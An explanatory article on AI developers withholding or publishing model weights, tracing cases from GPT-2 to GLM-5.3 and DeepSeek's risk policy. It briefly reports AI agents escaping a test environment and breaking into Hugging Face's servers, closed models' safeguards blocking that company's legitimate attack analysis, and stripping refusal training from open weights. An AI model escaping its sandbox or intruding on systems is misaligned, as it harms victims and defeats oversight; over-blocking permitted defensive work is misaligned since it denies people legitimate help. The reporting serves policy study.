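# When One AI Developer Withholds a Model and Another Publishes the Weights of a Comparable One

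## What does it mean to publish a model's weights, or to withhold them?

When an AI developer withholds a model because it considers the model too dangerous to publish, its decision does not prevent other developers from publishing comparable ones. If another developer does so, that choice affects everyone, because a comparable model is then in circulation regardless of the first developer's judgment.

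*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model. One company can therefore publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

### What the weights are

A language model is mostly one very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and they hold everything the model has learned. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing.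 Anyone with a copy can run the model, study its internal workings and train it further.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers publish the weights without the training data or training code. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did release weights, data and code together. Whether the data and code are also published matters less for safety than for science, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and alter it.

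### From internal use to a public download

Developers have several options between keeping a model internal and publishing its weights. These options differ in how much the developer can still see, change or take back.

| Form of release | What the developer sees | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, by its own staff | Everything | The whole model |
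| Selected partners, on the developer's servers | Each partner's requests | The model and its filters | Any partner's access |
| Hosted access for the public | Requests and answers, but little of what users do with them | The model and its filters, for all users at once | Single accounts or the whole service |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | Only later versions, which users may ignore | Nothing beyond its own download page |
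| Weights, training data and code | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | Only later versions, which others can now build without it | Nothing beyond its own download page |

Hosted access means using a model through the developer's website or its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The model stays on machines that the developer controls. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off users and discontinue the model. In 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI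 models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had been running a downloaded model on their own hardware, the developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably wouldn't have known what they were doing.

Hosting a model doesn't give its developer complete control over it. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model through the API, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can override the model's safety training this way. The social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework together, so it doesn't come from opponents of openness. Even so, the large difference in the table is between hosted access and downloadable weights, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang,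 2026) makes the same division.

Withholding a model means keeping it from general release because of its risks, either entirely or for all but selected users. The first two rows cover these cases. Most closed models belong in the third row, where the developer sells access to nearly anyone but doesn't release the weights.

A developer can also move down the table in steps, through a staged release. It gives access to one group of users at a time, or publishes smaller versions of a model before larger ones, and watches for harm between steps. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way. It first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened broader access and the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The pauses are useful only while the developer can still cancel the next step, and publishing the full weights is the last step.

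### Why nobody can take weights back

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publication cannot be reversed. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but deletion does not remove copies on private disks or other sites. A developer that hosts its own model can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas one that has published the weights can only release a new version, which users may not install.

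Waiting therefore keeps both options open, which is a good argument for caution while only one developer has a capability. If a rival publishes a comparable model in the meantime, the cautious developer can no longer keep that capability out of circulation. Waiting also depends on the developer being able to keep the weights secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but warns that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

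Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use. Some run on the developer's servers, such as filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the refusal training but not the filters or monitoring.

When the French developer Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, it told anyone running the model on their own machines to supply their own protection, because the safeguards on its API do not carry over automatically, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The report also gives Mistral's own measurement of the model's average refusal rate on harmful requests, 96.6% across three public tests, but that figure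 describes the model as Mistral shipped it. People who hold the weights can remove refusal training at a small fraction of the cost of training a model. Further training on harmless material also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards are more uncertain for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built this difference into its rules in December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company will assess hosted access and publication of the weights separately, and will test every model it plans to publish without the server-side safeguards. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval for the website or the API does not count as approval for download, so a model can pass one assessment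 and fail the other.

Hardware limits who can use published weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible. They report that running Llama 3.1 405B locally, even in a compressed form, takes at least eight top-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Tse and colleagues accordingly expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that one competent team can strip a model's safeguards and pass the result on to people who could not have done it themselves. The stripped copy needs the same hardware as the original, so this matters most for models that are cheap to run. But people can rent chips by the hour, and small models trained to imitate larger ones run on a personal computer, at some loss of ability.

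### One skill, two users

Developers often keep dangerous abilities in a model because the same abilities are useful. A capability is dual-use when it serves both harmful and beneficial ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software. If a model reads a program and finds a mistake that would let an outsider take control, it does much the same work for a maintainer who wants to patch the mistake as for an intruder who wants to exploit it, and their requests to the model may look identical.

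In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the safeguards on those models mistook the analysis for an attempted attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models. Advocates of open weights cite the incident, and it is a fair point in their favour. It also shows that a downloaded model will do this kind of work for anyone who asks.

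Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers depends a good deal on how quickly defenders can respond. In software this can be fast, because they can find a flaw, write a fix and distribute it over the same network that carries the attacks. This is the reason for giving selected defenders early access to a capable model, before it or a similar one becomes public. But patches protect only the systems whose owners install them, and Zhang notes that an attacker needs a single working exploit while a defender has to cover every way in. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

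Defences against biological threats take longer to deploy than software patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics, which take physical production and a lot of organisation. This imbalance between attack and defence is central to a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Anthropic published in July 2026. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case, for which his model is the American Covid vaccine programme. He says testing before release should confirm or refute this worry. If he is right, the argument that openness helps defenders is considerably weaker for pathogens than for software.

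### What open weights are good for

Publishing a model's weights has benefits beyond defence. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines need not send its data to anyone else, which matters to holders of sensitive records. It can also adapt the model to work that no large company finds worthwhile. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

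Researchers need a model's weights for some of their most important work, including many studies of how the model arrives at its answers, and an API does not supply them. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, for which Willison (2026) counts 235 signatory companies in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since it can fail in ways that nobody outside can detect. They are right, and people who favour withholding tend to overlook this.

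Publishing weights may also reduce what customers pay. The bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. One firm's account of its own savings is weak evidence about a whole economy, and Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute overall. Still, lower costs would be unsurprising, because customers who can switch models have more bargaining power.

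Open weights also give users access that no one can withdraw. Users see this as one of the main attractions of an ordinary open model, although the same irreversibility is the main objection to publishing a dangerous one. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and interest in European alternatives rose. Such a restriction cannot disable open weights that a customer has already downloaded, and a supplier cannot retire the version that a business has built its software around.

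Publishing the weights of ordinary models is no longer very controversial. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that even Amodei accepts that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public benefit. People still disagree about the few most capable models and their marginal risk, meaning whatever a release adds to what people can already do.

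### Three reasons for keeping weights back

Developers withhold weights because they fear misuse, are unsure how the model itself behaves, or want to make money. People conflate these reasons in public debate, although they call for different remedies.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because it could help attackers in cybersecurity, and gave access to selected organisations instead. If a developer's only worry is that people will misuse a model, then vetting users, filtering requests and monitoring accounts all help, and the developer may be able to offer hosted access quite widely while never publishing the weights.

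Doubts about behaviour concern what a model might do even when its users intend no harm. It might deceive them or act beyond its instructions, and in the worst case people might lose the ability to correct it or shut it down. Vetting customers does not address these risks. According to 刘, DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to, and includes loss of control among the four risks to test for before publication. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. They may be right about the evidence, but a developer cannot switch off a published model that misbehaves, as it could a hosted one, and that seems reason enough to test for loss of control before publication.

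A company may have commercial reasons to publish or withhold a model's weights, whether or not the model is dangerous. In January 2025, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* described how Chinese companies were making this choice. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, dismissed open source as a kind of tax on the gullible. Alibaba published its Qwen models and made its money on cloud services. The start-up 01.AI gave one model away and planned to build its business on better ones that it kept private.

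Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer withholds weights for commercial or safety reasons, because the weights stay private either way. Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to shield its business from competition. Amodei rejected the charge in July 2026 and said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He has also conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that this was ever his goal. A developer's decisions about hosted access are better evidence of its motive than its statements. A company that sells access to anyone and withholds only the weights is doing what a purely commercial company would do, so its conduct is little evidence of either motive. Turning away paying customers,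 as Anthropic did with Mythos, means giving up revenue, which a commercial motive alone explains less well unless the publicity is worth more than the lost sales.

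## When has one developer published what another withheld?

Since 2019, there have been few cases in which one developer withheld a model because of its risks and another published the weights of a comparable model while the first was still holding back. In other cases that people cite alongside these, the published model was clearly weaker, a government imposed the restriction, or the first developer only postponed a release by a few weeks.

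| Withheld | Published | Interval | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (OpenAI, February 14, 2019) | OpenGPT-2 (two Brown University graduates, August 22, 2019) | 6 months | Full match |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 6, 2022) | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI and partners, August 22, 2022) | 4½ months | Full match |
| An open-weight model (OpenAI, July 11, 2025) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 11, 2025) | Same day | Poor: OpenAI published its own model 25 days later |
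| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US Commerce Department, June 12, 2026) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 16, 2026) | 4 days | Poor: a government order, and a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 7, 2026) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 27, 2026) | Under 4 months | Partial: much weaker at carrying out attacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 7, 2026) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 28, 2026) | Nearly 5 months | The closest match of 2026 |

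### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types, on February 14, 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, and withheld the other three and the training data. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and phishing.

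OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages. It published one with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million on August 20, and looked for signs of misuse in between. It also shared the larger versions early with researchers at four institutions, who studied questions such as how convincing readers found the output.

Meanwhile, outsiders were rebuilding the version that OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, and a determined student could get enough computing power. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a full-size model and would publish it on July 1. After talking to OpenAI's staff and others, he decided not to, because he had come to think that overriding another group's safety decision would set a bad precedent, even if this model did no harm. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

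On August 20 OpenAI observed that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published one under the name OpenGPT-2. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. They thought that withholding GPT-2 gave little protection because so many people could reproduce it, and that researchers needed models like it to learn how to detect machine-written text.

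OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on November 5. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. OpenAI also had some evidence that releasing the full model would change little. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, though it warned that platforms would need other defences too.

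GPT-2 was fairly harmless, and people often describe this episode as a false alarm, but the harmlessness of a weak model is poor evidence about stronger ones. The episode is more useful for showing how short OpenAI's lead was. Two graduates caught up with the well-funded laboratory before it had finished its staged release, despite its six-month head start.

### GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API and did not publish the weights. It said that the API would pay for research, that few outsiders could run so large a model anyway, and that it could respond to misuse of the API. Two years later BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers, published the weights of BLOOM, a model of similar size. This is at best a partial match, because OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons and BLOOM generally performed less well than GPT-3.

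OpenAI's next major restriction was on DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into an image. OpenAI announced the model on April 6, 2022, and at first gave access to only a few hundred people, many of them its own staff. Its risk assessment, *DALL·E 2 Preview* (2022), covered explicit images, harassment, disinformation and bias. OpenAI had removed explicit images from the training data, and it filtered users' requests. In July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list.

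Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion on August 22. It had worked on the model with researchers in Munich and the company Runway. The model could run on a good gaming computer. Its licence forbade harmful uses, and the accompanying software included a filter for sexual images that users could switch off by changing a few lines of code. Stability AI had given the weights to researchers earlier that month, and a copy had leaked to the forum 4chan before the public release.

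Stable Diffusion's pictures were roughly as good as DALL-E 2's. It was better at making explicit images, one of the uses that worried OpenAI, because its makers had left many such images in the training data. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on September 28, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's weights came out, and said better filters had made this possible.

Documenting the harms took about a year. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a paper from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection organisation Thorn, described how offenders were using Stable Diffusion, and versions they had retrained, to make sexual images of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that 20,254 AI-generated images had been posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged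 2,978 to be criminal under UK law.

Stability AI tried to correct the problem in November 2022 by releasing version 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Many users disliked the new version and kept using the old one, which they already had on their own machines. OpenAI's concern about image models was therefore well founded, unlike its concern about GPT-2, but its restrictions applied only to DALL-E 2.

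### A postponement in July 2025

OpenAI published no weights of a new language model for more than five years after GPT-2. In 2025 it promised to publish the weights of a new model, then postponed the release. On July 11 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI was postponing it again, without setting a new date, to allow time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas.

On the same day, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model that was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. Moonshot could not have been responding to Altman's announcement, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how Kimi K2 compared with OpenAI's unreleased model. OpenAI published the weights of that model, gpt-oss, on August 5, after tests in which it had tried to make the model dangerous.

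The delay lasted 25 days and ended in publication, so it was closer to a staged release than to a withheld model. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, since a company about to publish its first open weights in years would have had a commercial reason to look closely at a strong new rival. There is no good evidence that this influenced OpenAI, and the tests it ran are some evidence that its stated reason was genuine.

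### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to create a defender-first window, a head start for repairing important software before attackers had a similar tool.

In its announcement, Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and warned that the effects on economies and national security could be severe. Nathan Lambert (2026) collected this forecast and others from the same week in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected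 chaos, because attackers would have previously unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all the world's software.

Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, considers much of this language exaggerated. The forecasts are still useful because they were specific enough to check. They were about what would happen once people outside a small circle had a model like Mythos Preview, and by the end of August anyone could download one that came fairly close.

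### The Commerce Department's order and GLM-5.2

On June 12 the US Commerce Department temporarily restricted access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the government imposed the restriction, it is not evidence of whether Anthropic itself was willing to withhold the models.

Within days, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell a work almost without conditions. The trade press gave the date as June 13, and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) described the model as open on June 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dates the open-weight release to June 16. The later date is more likely for the weights, because Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published on Thursday, June 25, placed the release in the previous week, which includes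 Tuesday the 16th but not Saturday the 13th. Z.ai probably announced the model first and uploaded the weights three days later.

The timing gave Z.ai a good sales argument. According to The Context, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that no company or government could cut off. Z.ai could not have built the model in the four days after the order, so the order could have affected only when and how the company released it.

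GLM-5.2 also did not replace what the Commerce Department had restricted. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public in February. Anyone who had lost access to Mythos 5 could therefore download a model close to the one Anthropic had made public four months earlier. By the same measure, probably no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview two months after its announcement.

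Axios reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed and found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Z.ai might have trained the model, without permission, on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a practice known as distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If Z.ai did this, hosted access to the American models helped produce an open-weight competitor.

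CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison. However, GLM-5.2 appeared harder to manipulate through cleverly worded requests than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI finished this work on July 8 and published it on July 17. By then people had been able to download the model for a month, so the results could inform users and governments but could no longer affect the decision to publish.

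In one early defensive use, Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at their company, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and uploaded the weights on July 27, which gave governments eleven days to test the model before publication. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, says in its introduction that the weights were due for release by July 27. The two institutes therefore apparently finished at least their first tests while Moonshot could still have changed its plans.

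They found little reason for it to do so. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports their results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to attack hardened software. The most serious outcome is for the model to run code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 did not manage this on any task, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

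Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, an excellent general model, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI were still restricting access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading closed models at hacking, the skill for which Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. A strong open-weight release therefore doesn't always make the withheld ability publicly available.

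### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3 for two weeks

On Friday, August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would not publish the weights for another two weeks, though it had published GLM-5.2 quickly. It cited the model's cyber abilities. The model card that accompanies the weights, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says these abilities "developed faster than we expected".

According to Axios, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI explains that the model became better at exploiting flaws than the company had aimed for. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

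Z.ai's model card also shows that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that the whole improvement came from further training on tasks. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, so anyone who wanted to improve its hacking abilities already had a starting point. They would still have needed suitable practice tasks, substantial computing power, and the skill to use them. Even so, the two-week delay held back a training result that a capable laboratory could perhaps have approached on its own.

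### Who had GLM-5.3 during the delay

Axios reported that Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to the model, in controlled environments. But DeepLearning.AI lists the model as available through Z.ai's API and through subscriptions costing $18 to $168 a month. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, named the same channels before the weights came out.

The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that the partner programme covered security testing while ordinary customers used the model through Z.ai's servers. In that case, Z.ai withheld only the weights. A malicious subscriber could already try to use GLM-5.3 for an attack, though Z.ai could see the requests and close the account. The restriction was much looser than Anthropic's in April, when ordinary customers had no access to Mythos Preview.

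Z.ai presented the model mainly as a tool for defenders. It reported that its models, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. According to SemiAnalysis, the flaws had existed for an average of 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were of critical or high severity, while SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 as medium to high, a much weaker claim. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

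On August 17 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's launch page. OpenAI's credibility on this subject is weakened because it sells a competing product and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers a few weeks earlier. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model after publication.

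### What changed before the weights came out

Z.ai promised on August 14 to publish the weights in two weeks, and it published them on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology report from the following day, confirms that Z.ai announced the release the previous evening. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, also gives August 28 but writes that Z.ai had let its announced date pass. The company seems to have kept its promise, since August 28 is exactly two weeks after August 14.

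Li Zixuan, speaking for Z.ai, said publicly that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. Z.ai had said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Outsiders have little evidence to check either claim. Z.ai's model card lists results on sixteen benchmarks, none of which measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. The card's scores for finding and exploiting flaws are the same as those Z.ai gave on August 14, so either the two weeks of work left the model's cyber abilities intact or Z.ai did not repeat the tests. Cornelißen concludes that nobody outside the company can judge what the delay achieved, which seems right.

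GLM-5.3 was released under its own licence instead of the MIT licence. People can still use, alter and sell the model, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must pass a security review by Z.ai before offering it to others as a service. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which could offer the model to a great many users. It does not apply to individuals who download a copy, and criminals are unlikely to comply with the licence anyway.

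Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on August 27 under the plain MIT licence. It has 320 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for the large model. Users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, had already been trying it under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who had made it.

Size limits who can run the large version. The full files take up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most heavily compressed copy, which is clearly lower in quality, needs 217. Cornelißen calculates that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version. He argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who could afford that computer could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. His point about price is reasonable, but he accepts that no provider can refuse requests made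 to a private copy, and serious attackers may well consider that worth €10,000.

Demand was high in any case. Z.ai's model card showed 410,074 downloads in one month. Such counts include automated and repeated downloads, so far fewer people and organisations must have a working copy.

GLM-5.3 is the closest published counterpart to Mythos Preview in 2026. In Z.ai's own tests, it did slightly better than the leading American models at finding known flaws and clearly worse at building exploits. By late August, Anthropic was also offering Fable 5 commercially with safeguards, so the contrast was partly between open weights and supervised access. Nearly five months had passed since the announcement of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a similar lag of four to seven months between two slightly older open models and the closed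 ones.

### After GLM-5.3

Little seemed to happen in the first month. In early October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, but that there was little public evidence of any great change. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

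A run of bad news followed, which people named "Black October". Researchers disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage code. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

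On October 30 Lambert revisited his claim and stood by most of it, but he said he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He maintained that the chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products and had not brought down public infrastructure.

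His revised view fits the evidence better than his original one, though the evidence is hard to interpret. A rise in disclosed flaws is partly good news, because flaws are usually disclosed so that others can fix them. Closed models were also finding flaws, and one cannot tell from a disclosure which model found the flaw. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency exchanges suffered enormous thefts long before any of these models existed. Attackers were also using AI before GLM-5.3 was available to download. In the week it was announced, researchers at the security company Dream described an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

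Attributing attacks to GLM-5.3 may never become much easier, because people who run it on their own machines leave no record with Z.ai. A lack of confirmed attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted model. It is still some evidence against the forecast of immediate disaster, because a disaster on the scale Wiblin had in mind would have been hard to miss.

The clearest demonstration of what GLM-5.3 can do comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, which used the model to build a web page that attacks the Firefox browser. If someone opened the page, the attacker could copy files from their computer. Lambert notes that a real attacker would still need to lure victims to such a page, so finding the flaw is only one of several steps. But criminals have been luring people to web pages for decades, and that is probably the easier part.

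### Chinese developers become more cautious

By December, Alibaba and Tencent had also shown caution by releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Z.ai had instead delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, then published them with the model's hacking scores unchanged. Caution was still uncommon among Chinese developers. The same Bulgarian report cites an October analysis by SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of them.

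On December 3, DeepSeek published a risk policy that sets conditions for future releases, including restrictions on publishing weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some of their own training on safety grounds. DeepSeek said it remained committed to open weights.

The framework sorts each new model into one of three levels, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 刘, the levels work as follows:

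- **L1:** the model is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the usual safety tests.
- **L2:** the model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model, but does not reach the best closed ones. DeepSeek must carry out further analysis and apply strict measures to reduce the risk.
- **L3:** the model equals or exceeds the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

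At DeepSeek, an internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model. Its members come from the company's management and teams, with outside experts joining when necessary, so DeepSeek still judges its own releases. The company also sets the red lines. Actualno quotes it as saying that these depend mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that is still developing.

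The levels depend on what other developers have already done. A model that DeepSeek would have placed at L2 for cyberattacks in July could fall to L1 in September because Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 in the meantime. GLM-5.3 would have been hard to classify, since Z.ai's tests suggest it belonged at L3 for finding flaws and L2 for exploiting them. The decision to publish it might have depended on which skill the committee considered more dangerous.

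## How close were the published models to the withheld ones?

Stricter tests put GLM-5.2 well behind Anthropic's withheld Mythos model, although headlines in the summer of 2026 had declared the two a match. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by then the best closed models had pulled ahead again. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task being tested.

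### The headlines of June 2026

Sivesind (2026) wrote in the headline of *Alert*, an article for the trade site SecureWorld, that GLM-5.2 "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". The article cited reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* and a test by Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) suggests the comparison in its title, but its table of results does not include Mythos, so the test could not show that GLM-5.2 had matched it.

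Semgrep tested for one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A web application has this flaw if it returns a record to anyone who requests it by number, without checking whether the record belongs to them. A logged-in user can change the number in the web address and read a stranger's data. Because the mistake is a missing check, no line of the code looks dangerous, and to find the flaw a model has to work out who should be allowed to see each record.

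Semgrep ranked models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports). F1 is low if either is low. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20%.

This was a respectable result for a free model, but Semgrep warned that it came from "one task, one dataset, one run". The warning proved justified in August, when Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reported a score of only 26.8% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The model's precision was high, but its recall was 16%, so it missed about five of every six real flaws. Claude Opus 5, a newer closed model, scored 65.6%.

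The software around a model also made a large difference. Semgrep has a program that lists the points where outsiders can send requests to an application and directs the model to each one. With this program, GPT-5.5's score rose from 20% to 61%, a larger difference than between any two models that worked without it. A weaker model with good software can therefore outperform a stronger one that gets only a prompt.

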